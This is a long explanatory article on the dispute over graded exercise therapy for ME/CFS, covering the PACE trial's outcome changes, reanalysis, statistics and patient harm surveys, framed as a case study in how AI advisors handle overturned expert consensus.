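# How AI Advisors Should Handle Expert Consensus That Is Later Overturned: The Case of Exercise Therapy for ME/CFS

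## What is the ME/CFS exercise dispute, and what does it have to do with AI advice?

Myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS) is a disabling long-term illness of unknown cause. From 2007 to 2021, official guidance in England recommended treating it with graded exercise therapy (GET), in which patients increase their physical activity in steps. Many patients said the treatment made them worse, and critics found flaws in the largest trial supporting it. In 2021 the guideline body reversed its advice, although some researchers, including the leaders of that trial, still defend GET as safe and moderately effective. The dispute is a useful test for AI advisors (language models that people ask for advice) because they learn from what experts have written, and the older papers recommending GET are still available even though the official advice has changed.

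### The illness

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, cites data suggesting that over 250,000 people in England and Wales have ME/CFS, with about 2.4 times as many women affected as men. Doctors have no diagnostic test for it and no agreed definition. An infection seems to trigger many cases. People with a mild form can often keep a job, usually by giving up their social life and spending weekends recovering. About a quarter of patients have severe disease and cannot leave their house or bed. A few cannot swallow and may need a feeding tube. Older papers use the names CFS or CFS/ME, and researchers have long disagreed about whether ME and CFS are one disease or two.

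The dispute centres on post-exertional malaise (PEM), a worsening of symptoms after even a small physical, mental or social effort. According to NICE, the worsening typically comes 12 to 48 hours later and lasts for days or even weeks. A patient who goes for a walk on Monday afternoon may feel no worse that evening and be in bed on Wednesday. The delay makes it hard for patients and therapists to tell which effort was too much, or to notice in time that a new level of activity is too high.

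### What graded exercise asks of a patient

PACE, a UK trial of 641 patients published in 2011, compared GET with two other therapies and with specialist medical care alone. In GET, a physiotherapist first assessed what the patient could do and set a baseline of activity the patient could sustain. The two then agreed a home exercise programme with target heart rates and planned each following fortnight together (White, Sharpe and colleagues, 2007, *Protocol for the PACE trial*). Patients could attend up to 14 sessions over 23 weeks, weekly at first and then every two weeks, with one more at 36 weeks. The aim was 30 minutes of light exercise five times a week, after which the exercise became more intense (White, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2011, *Comparison of adaptive pacing therapy, cognitive behaviour therapy, graded exercise therapy*). Most people chose walking.

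*Incremental physical activity for chronic fatigue syndrome/myalgic encephalomyelitis* (2015), from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP), sets the increases in exercise time at 10–20% every one or two weeks. A patient who starts with a ten-minute walk would reach half an hour in about six weeks by adding 20% a week, or in about 24 weeks by adding 10% a fortnight. If symptoms rise after an increase, the patient stays at that level until the symptoms ease, and then goes up again.

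NICE and the PACE team disagree about how rigid the steps were. NICE defines GET by its "fixed incremental increases", whereas the PACE team describes increases that patient and therapist negotiated. Two critics of the trial examined its therapist manual in *The PACE Trial’s GET Manual for Therapists Exposes the Fixed Incremental Nature* (2025) and concluded that the increments were fixed. The disagreement matters because the 2021 guideline rules out programmes with fixed increments and names GET as the example.

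### Two readings of the same relapse

GET is based on the deconditioning model, in which a person who falls ill rests and loses fitness. Ordinary effort then feels harder, so the person does less and loses more fitness. According to the model, this cycle keeps the illness going whatever started it, but the physical changes can be undone, so a gradual return to activity should reverse the cycle. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), the talking therapy that PACE also tested, assumes that patients also come to fear activity and avoid it, so the therapist helps them test that fear by doing slightly more.

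The deconditioning model was attractive at the time because it offered patients a way to get better. The PACE investigators recalled in *The planning, implementation and publication of a complex intervention trial* that when they first applied for funding in 1998, doctors often recommended rest as the only useful treatment, while two small trials of GET and two of CBT had given promising results.

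Many patients held a different theory. Its milder form, the "envelope" theory, holds that ME/CFS is an organic disease that no change in behaviour can reverse, and that it leaves the patient with a small, finite supply of energy. On this view, the sensible approach is pacing, which means planning activity to stay within that limit. PACE tested a version of pacing, advising patients in that group against activities that demanded more than 70% of the energy they felt they had. Some critics go further and hold that exertion itself does damage. *The PACE Trial's GET Manual* cites a series of studies reporting physiological abnormalities after exercise, and infers that any exercise treatment is harmful for these patients. The studies don't establish that, since an abnormal response to exercise could in principle coexist with a benefit from careful training. But the abnormalities do make the patients'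 reports harder to dismiss as fear.

The main disagreement is over what a rise in symptoms after exercise means. The RACGP tells clinicians that a mild, passing increase is a normal response to doing more, and that a severe or lasting one means the activity was excessive. On the rival view, the increase is the disease getting worse, and a programme that waits for it to pass and then raises activity again repeats what caused it. Neither approach is obviously the cautious one. Advice to stay within one's limits may keep people disabled who could have improved if the deconditioning model is right, but if the model is wrong, GET can bring on a relapse, which NICE warns may reduce a person's energy limits for the long term.

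### How trials are supposed to settle such questions

A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance, so the groups start out alike on average and a later difference between them is probably due to the treatment. PACE had four groups of about 160 patients. Where they can, researchers also use blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who receives which treatment, for instance by giving one group a dummy pill. Patients can't be blinded to a course of exercise. In PACE, the patients, therapists and doctors all knew who was receiving which treatment, and only the statistician who ran the main analysis was blinded.

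That matters more for patient-reported outcomes, which patients rate themselves, such as fatigue scores. Both of PACE's main outcomes were patient-reported. If a therapist encourages patients to think of their symptoms as less threatening, they may rate their fatigue lower without being able to do any more. Queen Mary University of London's *PACE Trial* page gives the trial team's response. Before treatment began, patients expected least from CBT and most from pacing, yet CBT had among the best results and pacing did not. This counts against the idea that patients' initial expectations produced the result, but it doesn't show what they came to expect during months of therapy.

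A protocol is a plan, written before the results are known, that sets out what a trial will measure and how. Under the PACE protocol, for example, a patient's fatigue counted as improved if the score on an 11-point scale halved or fell to 3 or less. This stops researchers from seeing the data first and then choosing the measure that makes the treatment look best. The PACE team later changed some of its measures. The best-known dispute about the trial is whether this was outcome switching, which means reporting a different measure of success from the planned one.

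Single trials seldom decide a guideline. A systematic review assesses together all the studies that meet stated criteria, and reviewers commonly rate the certainty of the result with GRADE, a standard system with four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and reviewers lower the rating for problems such as a risk of bias, too few participants, or participants who differ from the patients the advice is for. A rating of "very low" means that the true effect may be quite different from the estimate, not that the treatment has failed. Both sides in the ME/CFS dispute have had reason to confuse the two.

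### The dispute by date

- August 2007: NICE published *Chronic fatigue syndrome/myalgic encephalomyelitis (or encephalopathy)* (2007), which recommended GET and CBT for people with mild or moderate illness.
- February 2011: *The Lancet* published PACE online. The investigators concluded that GET and CBT were safe and moderately helpful additions to specialist care.
- September 2016: after a tribunal ruling, Queen Mary University of London released data on individual patients, which let outsiders reanalyse the trial. A day earlier the PACE team had put out its own analysis following the original protocol.
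- October 2019: Cochrane, a UK-based charity known for its systematic reviews, published an amended review of exercise therapy for the illness. Its editor-in-chief said that the review still used methods from 2002 and studies with definitions from the 1990s, and promised a full update.
- October 2021: NICE replaced its guideline. The new text, which the ME Association's *NICE Guideline > Incorporating physical activity and exercise* reproduces, tells clinicians not to offer GET. It still allows supervised activity programmes, but these start below the patient's baseline and move down as well as up.
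- December 2024: Cochrane dropped the promised update. Cochrane's *Update on ‘Exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome’* gives as reasons too little new research and a lack of resources to oversee the work.

The dispute continued after the 2021 guideline. In *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence* (2023), Peter White, who led PACE, and 50 co-authors called the change a U-turn and blamed NICE's handling of the evidence. When the RACGP revised its page in April 2024, it kept its recommendation but lowered the grade from "Strong" to "Moderate". On the other side, The Sick Times' *Really pissed off* (2025) reported that more than 15,000 people had signed a petition asking Cochrane to withdraw its review.

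### Why this is hard for a language model

A language model gets most of its knowledge from the text it was trained on. When NICE withdraws a recommendation, the papers, leaflets and textbook chapters that repeated it remain in that text. The text includes decades of publications supporting GET and a much shorter run of official documents opposing it. It also includes years of objections from patients, but a reader in 2015 who ranked sources by authority would have put those near the bottom. A model that gives the answer most common in respectable sources may therefore keep recommending GET, fluently and with references.

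Many AI advisors add retrieval, in which the system fetches documents and the model answers from them. This should often prevent stale advice, but much depends on which document the system fetches. Hilda Bastian, who leads the independent advisory group for the abandoned Cochrane update, writes that Cochrane reissued its review as a new version in December 2024 without changing the review itself. A system that prefers recent documents would find a review dated 2024 but built on methods from 2002. The RACGP page has a note that Cochrane is "currently updating" the review, which stopped being true eight months after the page was last updated.

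Making models quicker to doubt experts would also carry risks, as another episode in ME/CFS research shows. In 2009 a team reported in *Science* that it had found a retrovirus, XMRV, in the blood of people with chronic fatigue syndrome, and some patients began taking antiviral drugs. Other laboratories could not reproduce the finding. Laboratory contamination turned out to be the likely explanation, and the journal retracted the paper in 2011. An advisor that treated the doubts about XMRV as another case of doctors dismissing patients would have encouraged people to treat an infection they did not have. The risk is larger outside ME/CFS, because a general chatbot with a habit of siding with dissenters would also side with people who reject vaccines or want to stop a medicine that is keeping them well.

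### Three situations that an advisor can be in

What an advisor should do depends on the expert consensus on the day of the question. Consensus here means the position that the main guideline bodies and most specialists hold on that day.

The expert consensus may already have changed when someone asks about it. For example, the health service in England used to recommend GET but has not done so since October 2021. An AI advisor that gets this wrong is out of date, and newer training text or better retrieval can fix the error.

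The experts may instead be openly split. Patients in England and Australia can get opposite advice from reputable national bodies. An up-to-date answer can still mislead if it presents one side's view as the consensus. A useful answer includes who recommends what, the evidence for each recommendation, and the facts about the patient that affect the choice. For GET, the most important of these facts is whether the patient has PEM, because many of the trials used definitions of the illness that did not require it.

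The hardest situation is when the consensus is wrong and no official body has said so. If the critics are right about GET, England was in this situation for most of the years between 2007 and 2021. In that case, a model with perfect access to the current guideline would have given harmful advice. It could have done better only by weighing for itself the lack of blinding, the self-rated outcomes and the patients' reports of harm. But without hindsight, this situation looks much like the far more common one in which the official bodies are right and a determined minority is mistaken. In both, unhappy patients and a few credentialed critics oppose the guideline.

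## What did the PACE trial find, and how did changing its outcomes change the result?

After a year in the PACE trial, patients who had GET or CBT rated their fatigue and physical function moderately better than patients who only saw a specialist doctor. But the investigators changed their measures of success between the protocol and the published papers. By the published measures, about 60% of patients improved with either therapy and 22% recovered. By the protocol's measures, about 20% improved and between 4% and 7% recovered. The investigators and their critics agree on these figures but disagree about which measures should count, and about how far anyone can trust self-ratings from patients who knew which treatment they were getting.

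### Who took part and what they received

Between March 2005 and November 2008, White and colleagues recruited the 641 patients from six specialist clinics in England and Scotland. Everyone had to meet the Oxford criteria, a broad definition that requires disabling fatigue as the main symptom and excludes people with certain other diagnoses. Under narrower definitions, 67% met the international criteria for CFS, and 51% met the London criteria for ME, which require fatigue after exertion. The results were much the same in both subgroups. The investigators excluded anyone who could not attend hospital, so the findings don't cover housebound or bedbound people. The average patient was 38 years old and had typically been ill for nearly three years. Almost half also had a depressive or anxiety disorder.

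To enter the trial, patients also needed poor enough scores on two questionnaires, which the trial later used to measure its main outcomes. The Chalder Fatigue Questionnaire has 11 questions, each with four answers from "less than usual" to "much more than usual". Researchers can either give one point for every answer that is worse than usual, for a total between 0 and 11, or give each answer 0 to 3 points, for a total between 0 and 33. Patients had to score at least 6 out of 11. The physical function part of the SF-36 health survey asks how far health limits ten activities, such as walking 100 metres. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. Patients had to score no more than 65. This limit was 60 for the first 11 months, until the investigators raised it to bring in more patients.

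All four groups had at least three appointments with a specialist doctor, who explained the illness, advised against extremes of rest and activity, and prescribed medicines for problems such as pain and poor sleep. One group got nothing more. Each of the other three groups also had up to 15 sessions of a different therapy: GET with a physiotherapist, CBT with a psychologist or nurse, or adaptive pacing therapy with an occupational therapist. Researchers assessed patients after 12, 24 and 52 weeks, and about 95% provided their main scores at 52 weeks.

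### The published results

At 52 weeks, patients given GET scored an average of 3.2 points better on the 33-point fatigue scale than patients given specialist care alone, and 9.4 points better on physical function. For CBT, the differences were 3.4 and 7.1 points. Pacing did no better than specialist care alone. White and colleagues considered a difference clinically useful if it reached 2 points for fatigue or 8 points for function. CBT's effect on function fell just short of the threshold, and the other three differences exceeded it. Patients in the GET and CBT groups also reported less post-exertional malaise. White and colleagues concluded that all the treatments were safe, but patient surveys contradict this.

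The investigators called the benefit moderate, and their figures support that. In every group, at most 30% of patients finished within what the paper defined as the normal range on both questionnaires, and at most 41% rated their overall health as much better.

The investigators also counted how many patients had improved by at least 2 points for fatigue and 8 for function. The proportion was 59% with CBT, 61% with GET and 45% with specialist care alone. The therapies therefore account for the improvement of roughly 15 patients in every hundred, and another 45 would probably have improved without them. The investigators labelled this count "post-hoc", meaning it was not part of the planned analysis.

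Two years later, *Recovery from chronic fatigue syndrome after treatments given in the PACE trial* (White, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2013) made the boldest claim, that 22% of patients had recovered with CBT and 22% with GET, compared with 8% with pacing and 7% with specialist care alone. By those figures, treating seven patients with either CBT or GET produces one extra recovery.

### The same patients by the protocol's measures

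The protocol had set stricter criteria for both improvement and recovery. To count as improved or recovered, a patient had to meet every condition listed under that heading.

| | Protocol (2007) | Published papers (2011, 2013) |
|---|---|---|
| **Improvement** | | |
| Physical function (0–100) | 75 or more, or a rise of at least 50% | A rise of at least 8 points |
| Fatigue | 3 or less out of 11, or a fall of at least 50% | A fall of at least 2 points out of 33 |
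| Patients improved | CBT 20%, GET 21%, specialist care alone 10% | CBT 59%, GET 61%, specialist care alone 45% |
| **Recovery** | | |
| Physical function (0–100) | 85 or more | 60 or more |
| Fatigue | 3 or less out of 11 | 18 or less out of 33 |
| Overall health, self-rated | "Very much better" | "Much better" or "very much better" |
| Diagnosis | No longer meets any of three definitions of the illness | No longer meets the Oxford criteria, which include the trial's entry scores |
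| Patients recovered | CBT 7%, GET 4%, specialist care alone 3% | CBT 22%, GET 22%, specialist care alone 7% |

A patient whose physical function score rose from 40 to 50 would count as improved under the published measure, but the protocol would have required a score of 60.

Outsiders could calculate the protocol's results only after a legal fight. After 2011 the university received many requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the UK law that gives the public access to information held by public bodies. The investigators wrote in *The planning, implementation and publication of a complex intervention trial* that they had tried to be open while protecting medical confidentiality. By then, two people had appealed to a tribunal over refused requests and lost. The tribunal called one of the requests "vexatious". A later request by Alem Matthees, a patient in Australia, succeeded. The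 Information Commissioner, who enforces the law, ordered the university to release the data, and in August 2016 a tribunal dismissed the university's appeal.

Matthees then worked on the main reanalysis, *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* (Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues, 2018). It applied the protocol's definitions to the released data and got the percentages in the middle column of the table. Its improvement rates match those the PACE team had put on its own website just before the release but never published in a journal. The released file lacked some details that the protocol's analysis would have taken into account, such as each patient's clinic and therapist. Wilshire and colleagues argued that this made little difference because those factors were evenly spread across the groups.

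Changing the definition of improvement affected the improvement rates much more than the gap between the groups. The rates for CBT and GET were 14 and 16 percentage points higher than for specialist care alone by the published measure, and 10 and 11 points higher by the protocol's. The gap in recovery rates shrank much more, from 15 points for both therapies to 4 for CBT and 1 for GET.

In the protocol, White and colleagues also predicted that 60% of patients would respond to CBT, 50% to GET and 10% to specialist care alone. The actual rates were 20%, 21% and 10%, so the prediction for specialist care was exactly right, but both therapies fell far short. However, White and colleagues had proposed that an improvement rate two to three times that of specialist care would be clinically important, and both therapies just about reached the bottom of that range.

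### A recovery score below the entry limit

The published recovery threshold for physical function drew the most criticism. A patient with a score of 65 was disabled enough to enter the trial, but could then get worse by five points and still meet the recovery threshold of 60.

To count as "recovered", such a patient also had to rate their overall health as much better and no longer meet the Oxford criteria. Because their physical function was still in the entry range, in practice they could stop meeting those criteria only if their fatigue improved. So the published definition required some real change in what patients reported. The 2011 paper's "normal range" was looser because it used only the fatigue and physical function scores. A patient who answered "more than usual" to seven of the fatigue questions and "no more than usual" to the other four would score 7 out of 11 on the scoring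 used for entry, which was bad enough to join the trial. The same answers would score 18 out of 33 on the scoring used for the normal range, which falls within that range. If this patient's physical function score was 65, they would be ill enough to enter the trial and also fall within the "normal range" on the same day.

The figure of 60 came from a survey of English adults, whose average score was 84 with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 24. White and colleagues set the bottom of the normal range one standard deviation below the average, at 60. They said they dropped the protocol's threshold of 85 because about half of the working-age population would fall below it.

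This method doesn't suit these scores because they aren't spread evenly around their average. One standard deviation above the average would be 108, on a scale that stops at 100. Most healthy people score near the top, while a minority of ill and elderly people lower the average and increase the standard deviation. In the sample of healthy adults under 60 that Wilshire and colleagues used for comparison, the median score was 100. They also noted that patients with mild heart failure average 57. Even in PACE's own protocol, which used other surveys, one standard deviation below the average was about 70.

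The investigators' better argument is that there is no agreed definition of recovery from this illness, and that the original one may have been too strict. Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019) replied to the reanalysis on behalf of the trial in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*. They said that they had tried several definitions, all of which favoured CBT and GET, and that they preferred the published one because its recovery rates agreed better with earlier studies and their clinical experience. But a trial is supposed to test such expectations, and a recovery rate can't confirm them if researchers picked the threshold because it gave the rate they expected.

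Sharpe and colleagues also noted that even by the protocol's definition, recovery was about twice as common with CBT and GET. That is true of CBT, at 7% against 3%. For GET the figures were 4% and 3%, a difference of one or two people in groups of 160.

### One result, three verdicts

To judge whether the difference between 20% and 10% is more than luck, researchers usually calculate a p value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the treatments were equally good. By convention, a p value below .05 counts as statistically significant. Wilshire and colleagues compared each therapy's improvement rate with that of specialist care alone and found p = .015 for CBT and p = .010 for GET, both well below .05.

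PACE involved several comparisons, and each one added another chance of a false positive. With six independent tests of treatments that don't work, the probability of at least one "significant" result at the .05 level is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing .05 by the number of comparisons, so whether PACE's results count as significant depends on how many comparisons are counted.

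| Comparisons counted | Threshold | CBT (p = .015) | GET (p = .010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six, as listed in the protocol | .0083 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Five, as in the later analysis plan | .010 | Not significant | Just reaches it |
| Two, as Sharpe and colleagues prefer | .025 | Significant | Significant |

Sharpe and colleagues called dividing the significance threshold by five or six excessive, since the critics were interested only in comparing CBT and GET with specialist care. Wilshire and Kindlon (2019), in *Response*, answered that they were working out what the trial would have reported if it had kept to its protocol, which had six comparisons. The PACE team's own analysis plan included a Bonferroni correction for five comparisons, so it is odd for the team to call five excessive. But the protocol that Wilshire and Kindlon relied on did not ask for any correction.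 It set the threshold for the main outcomes at .05, and both therapies meet that standard.

Apart from this choice, the result is also sensitive to how missing scores are handled. Wilshire and colleagues counted the few patients with missing scores as not improved, as the protocol required. When they left those patients out instead, the p values became .010 for CBT and .011 for GET, so with five comparisons it was CBT that just reached the threshold and GET that just missed it. That difference is too small to justify recommending one therapy over the other.

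The protocol also treated fatigue and physical function as separate main outcomes, and each therapy clearly improved one of them. With GET, 61% of patients improved in physical function, against 44% with specialist care alone (p = .002). With CBT, 26% improved in fatigue, against 13% with specialist care alone (p = .004). Both results remain significant when the significance threshold is divided by six, but CBT's effect on function and GET's effect on fatigue do not. The published differences in average scores also remain significant, since the largest of their four p values was .0068.

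The reanalysis found that the therapies roughly doubled a low rate of self-reported improvement, with moderate evidence that the difference wasn't due to chance. It therefore doesn't prove that the therapies did nothing, but it does undermine the claim that a fifth of patients recover.

### Who may change a plan, and when

The investigators' main defence is that they changed the measures before they looked at the results. Data collection ended in January 2010, and the trial's steering committee approved the new analysis plan that May. *A randomised trial of adaptive pacing therapy, cognitive behaviour therapy, graded exercise* (Walwyn, Potts and colleagues, 2013) sets out the plan and states that it was written without reference to the trial database. The team also had statistical reasons. A combined measure would not show whether a therapy helped with fatigue, disability or both, and average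 scores can detect smaller changes than a pass/fail threshold can.

The Health Research Authority, which oversees research ethics review in the UK's health service, later examined how the trial was run. According to Sharpe and colleagues, its review confirmed that the changes came before the analysis and recognised the trial's transparency. That timing answers the suspicion that the investigators tried different measures on the data and kept those that gave the best results, but it doesn't show whether the new measures were better.

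Wilshire and Kindlon still objected. They see a protocol as a contract that researchers should break only in extremely unusual circumstances, and they argued that a committee's approval is no substitute for a strong scientific reason. They also worried about changes made after researchers have begun to observe a trial's progress. This concern has some merit in PACE, because therapists and research staff knew which treatment each patient was getting and could form an impression of how patients were doing without opening the database. Their complaint that the plan was published two years after the results is weaker, because the committee had approved the plan nine months before the results came out.

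The change to the recovery definition is much less well documented. White and colleagues wrote that they changed its thresholds before the analysis, but Wilshire and colleagues found no document that dates the decision or shows that the steering committee approved it. In 2011, two years before the recovery paper appeared, the team published how many patients in each group met the new thresholds for fatigue and physical function. If the investigators settled on the recovery definition after that, they already knew the results for half of its criteria.

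PACE switched its outcomes in the usual sense of the term, although the investigators did so openly and told readers of the 2011 paper. Under the protocol, success meant that more patients passed a threshold, while in the 2011 paper it meant a better average score. Sharpe and colleagues deny that this was outcome switching, arguing that the main outcomes were always fatigue and physical function and only the scoring changed. The questionnaires did stay the same, but the team's own analysis plan describes a change to the outcomes themselves: "The primary outcomes were changed subsequently to measures on continuous scales."

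The more serious fault is that the PACE team left out the planned analysis. Wilshire and colleagues accept that the team could have reported it first and then compared average scores as a more sensitive test. Readers would then have had both sets of figures in 2011, rather than waiting five years for the less favorable set.

### Ratings from patients who knew their treatment

PACE also relied on self-ratings from unblinded patients, a weakness that no choice of threshold can fix. Wilshire and colleagues cite a review of trials in other disorders that tested the same treatment with and without blinding. When patients knew which treatment they were getting, the benefits they reported were 0.56 standard deviations larger on average. The PACE investigators put the effects of CBT and GET at 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations, so a bias of average size could account for all of the smallest effects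 and about two thirds of the largest. The review covered different treatments and illnesses, so it is only a rough guide to PACE, but it shows that the bias could be large enough to matter.

Sharpe and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that bias explains the results. Patients answered specific questions about fatigue and function instead of saying only whether they felt better. They answered about six months after the main course of therapy, when a placebo effect should have faded, although they had one more session at 36 weeks. The strongest reason is that pacing patients did no better than those given specialist care alone, despite high expectations at the start. They had as much time with a therapist as patients in the other therapy groups, and 84% of them had thought their therapy logical, the same share as for GET and more than the 71% for CBT.

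I think this is the best argument for the trial's results, but it is incomplete. Critics point out that once therapy had started, the CBT manual for patients described the treatment as "powerful and safe", and the GET manual described it as "one of the most effective therapy strategies currently known". According to Wilshire and colleagues, the pacing group got no such assurance. CBT also aimed to make patients focus less on their symptoms, which could in itself lower their fatigue scores, whereas patients in the pacing group were told to stay within their limits. The pacing group therefore controls well for time and attention but poorly for what the therapists told patients to believe.

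### Walking, fitness and work

PACE also included several measures that depend less on how patients feel about their symptoms, and the GET group did better on one of them, a walking test. After a year, patients in this group could walk about 30 metres farther in six minutes than patients who received specialist care alone, a difference of 10–12%. The CBT group showed no such gain. About three in ten GET patients did not complete the final walking test, so the result is somewhat uncertain. Wilshire and colleagues also thought the improvement was small. The GET patients gained 67 metres over the year, while a group of heart failure patients who started from a similar level gained 141 metres after three weeks of gentle exercise.

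The groups did not differ on a step test of fitness. This counts against the deconditioning model, in which GET works by restoring fitness. It doesn't rule out that GET helped patients in some other way, such as by making them more confident about moving around.

*Adaptive Pacing, Cognitive Behaviour Therapy, Graded Exercise, and Specialist Medical Care* (McCrone, Sharpe and colleagues, 2012) looked at employment and benefits. Patients who lost any work during the year lost an average of 145 days with GET, 151 with CBT and 142 with specialist care alone, which is no clear difference. The share of patients receiving illness or disability benefits rose in every group. This rise, which critics often cite, was smallest with GET (from 31% to 36%) and CBT (from 32% to 38%) and largest with specialist care alone (from 21% to 39%). I would not make much of this in either direction, because the groups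 started from different levels and ended up close together, and the later figures cover twelve months while the earlier ones cover six.

One result in the same paper does favour the therapies. Patients in the CBT and GET groups needed less unpaid care from family and friends than those given specialist care alone, a reduction worth almost £1,200 per patient over the year. But patients estimated the hours of care themselves, as they did their lost working days, so the figure may be biased in the same way as the main outcomes.

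The investigators give these measures less weight because returning to work also depends on the job market and on whether the person had a job before falling ill. White and colleagues also cite earlier research in which measured activity agreed poorly with patients' ratings of themselves. The critics reply that 83% of the patients were in work or would have worked if able, which left plenty of room for improvement. A substantial benefit from the therapies would probably have shown up somewhere in the fitness or employment figures, though a small one could easily have been missed.

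### Two and a half years later

The team wrote to patients at least two years after they had joined the trial, and about three quarters replied. The groups no longer differed significantly in fatigue or physical function. Patients who had received CBT or GET had kept their gains, and the others had improved to similar levels.

Sharpe and colleagues attribute this to the treatment patients had after the trial. Those who were still unwell could choose more treatment, and many in the pacing and specialist care groups went on to have CBT or GET. Comparisons between the groups were therefore no longer properly randomised, so the researchers looked at how each group changed over time and concluded that the benefits had lasted.

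Wilshire and colleagues checked this explanation by looking only at patients who had received no further CBT or GET. Among those who had specialist care alone, the average physical function score rose from 56.8 at one year to 62.6 at follow-up. The GET patients' average barely changed, from 62.8 to 62.5. So the control patients seem to have caught up without either therapy.

Sharpe and colleagues noted a problem with this comparison. Patients decided for themselves whether to have more therapy, and those who had no more had been less ill at one year. Only 49 of them came from the specialist care group. The investigators' approach doesn't work either, because it can't separate a therapy's lasting effect from the improvement patients would have had anyway. The follow-up provides no evidence that CBT and GET have long-term benefits over specialist care, but it doesn't rule them out.

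### Do other trials settle it?

Sharpe and colleagues end their defence by arguing that PACE does not stand alone, because earlier trials, systematic reviews and several later trials also found CBT and GET moderately effective. Wilshire and Kindlon respond that most of those trials were small, had no published plan, and relied on self-ratings from unblinded patients, and that journals are more likely to publish positive results. They also mention FINE, which the PACE team had described as its "sister" trial. In FINE, nurses delivered a related treatment in patients' homes, and the treatment showed no benefit at the main endpoint.

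The agreement between trials makes it unlikely that the PACE results were due to chance. It is much weaker evidence against bias, because if unblinded patients tend to overrate these therapies, they will do so in every trial that uses the same questions.

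## How much weight do patients' reports of harm deserve?

In surveys of people who had tried GET, on average about half said it made them worse. In PACE, by almost every measure, patients given GET were no more likely to get worse than patients given specialist care alone. Neither result gives a reliable rate of harm. The surveys probably attracted people who had been harmed, while PACE tested a cautious form of GET on patients who were well enough to attend a clinic. The surveys are good evidence that many people got worse during GET and weaker evidence that GET was the cause, but they can't show how often GET was the cause.

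### What patients told the surveys

The committee preparing NICE's 2021 guideline asked Forward-ME (2019), a group of UK charities and voluntary organisations, to collect patients' evidence on the harms of CBT and GET. Its online survey was open for three weeks in January 2019. Respondents were eligible if a clinician had diagnosed their ME/CFS and they had been offered CBT or GET in the UK since 2007. Researchers at Oxford Brookes University analysed the 2,274 eligible responses.

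Of the 428 people who started GET without CBT, 67% said their physical health got worse, 12% said it stayed the same and 13% said it improved. About 60% stopped before the end of the course. The share who described their illness as severe rose from 13% before GET to 35% afterwards. Among people who had CBT without GET, only 26% said their physical health got worse, and the share with severe illness rose less, from 11% to 19%.

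An earlier survey gave a similar result. The ME Association launched it on its website in May 2012 and opened it to anyone with the illness (Sanal-Hayes, Mclaughlin and colleagues, 2023, *A scoping review of 'Pacing' for management of Myalgic Encephalomyelitis/Chronic Fatigue Syndrome*). Geraghty, Hann and Kurtev analysed the 1,428 responses in *Myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome patients' reports of symptom changes* (2017). Among people whose course was mainly GET, 74% said their symptoms got worse and 12% said they improved. For pacing, 14% reported getting worse and 44% reported improving. Geraghty and colleagues also pooled ten other surveys from 2000 to 2015, in which 54% of patients reported getting worse with GET and about a quarter reported improving. The individual surveys vary widely, from 33% to 79% according to Wilshire and colleagues.

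Agreement between these surveys deserves the same caution as agreement between unblinded trials. If patient charities recruit most of the respondents, each new survey is likely to repeat the bias of the last one, and some people may have answered several of them. Forward-ME acknowledged that promotion by charities may have biased its results, but still concluded that they "show clearly" that both therapies are unsuitable, which is more than a survey of volunteers can establish.

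NICE's *Evidence reviews for the non-pharmacological management of ME/CFS* (2021) used randomised trials to judge how well treatments work, and a separate review of qualitative studies to learn what patients said about treatments in their own words. Because people with severe illness rarely take part in research, NICE (2021) also published work by the University of Manchester on involving them in the guideline. Qualitative evidence can't show how often a treatment causes harm, but it can show how a treatment goes wrong. In the written comments that Forward-ME collected, one person felt great immediately after exercise and then slowly crashed. Others improved, including one who returned to school full time and another who called GET the only treatment that had brought consistent, measurable gains.

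### What the PACE researchers recorded

In *Reporting of Harms Associated with Graded Exercise Therapy and Cognitive Behavioural Therapy*, Kindlon (2011) noted that trials in many fields report benefits more fully than harms, particularly when the treatment is not a drug. The PACE trial recorded harms more thoroughly than most. Research assistants interviewed patients three times during the year about new illnesses, visits to the doctor and medicines. Three specialists decided which events were serious without knowing which treatment the patient had received. They then learned the treatment and judged whether it might have caused the event.

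Dougall, Johnson and colleagues (2014), in *Adverse events and deterioration reported by participants in the PACE trial*, and White and colleagues reported these results:

| Share of patients | Pacing | CBT | GET | Specialist care alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious adverse event, whatever the cause | 9% | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| Serious reaction to a treatment | 1% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Physical function worse by at least 8 points out of 100 | 25% | 9% | 11% | 18% |
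| Fatigue worse by at least 2 points out of 33 | 13% | 9% | 7% | 14% |
| Overall health "much" or "very much" worse | 6% | 6% | 6% | 9% |

Serious adverse events are the only result here that counts against GET. White and colleagues counted 17 with GET and 7 with specialist care alone, a statistically significant difference (p = .043). But some patients had more than one event. The number of patients with at least one was 13 with GET and 7 with specialist care alone, a difference that chance could easily produce, and Dougall and colleagues found no significant difference across the four groups (p = .15). In the pacing group, whose therapy was meant to prevent overexertion, 15 people had a serious event.

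Fewer people declined in physical function in the GET group than in the pacing and specialist care groups. Differences this large across the four groups would rarely arise by chance (p < .001), but much of the contrast comes from the pacing group's poor result. Physical function worsened in 18 people in the GET group and 28 in the specialist care group, and a simple test comparing only these two groups gives about p = .11. PACE therefore provides no good evidence that GET protects patients from getting worse, but it is evidence against the claim that GET, as the trial delivered it, harmed most of them.

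These measures of deterioration are also self-ratings from unblinded patients, so any bias that exaggerated GET's benefit would have hidden some deterioration. The function and fatigue figures also compare only the start of the trial with week 52, so they don't count anyone who got worse in between but had returned to their starting level by week 52.

### Why the trial might have missed harm

The PACE trial used strict definitions of serious harm. A relapse counted as a serious adverse event only if it caused severe disability for at least four weeks without a break, sent the patient to hospital, or met one of the other criteria for an emergency. One person in the Forward-ME survey was confined to bed for three weeks after a single session of GET. In PACE, that relapse would probably have counted as non-serious. Another category, "serious deterioration", included a fall of 20 points in physical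 function at two assessments in a row. The average GET patient started at 37 points and would have had to lose more than half of them to meet that criterion.

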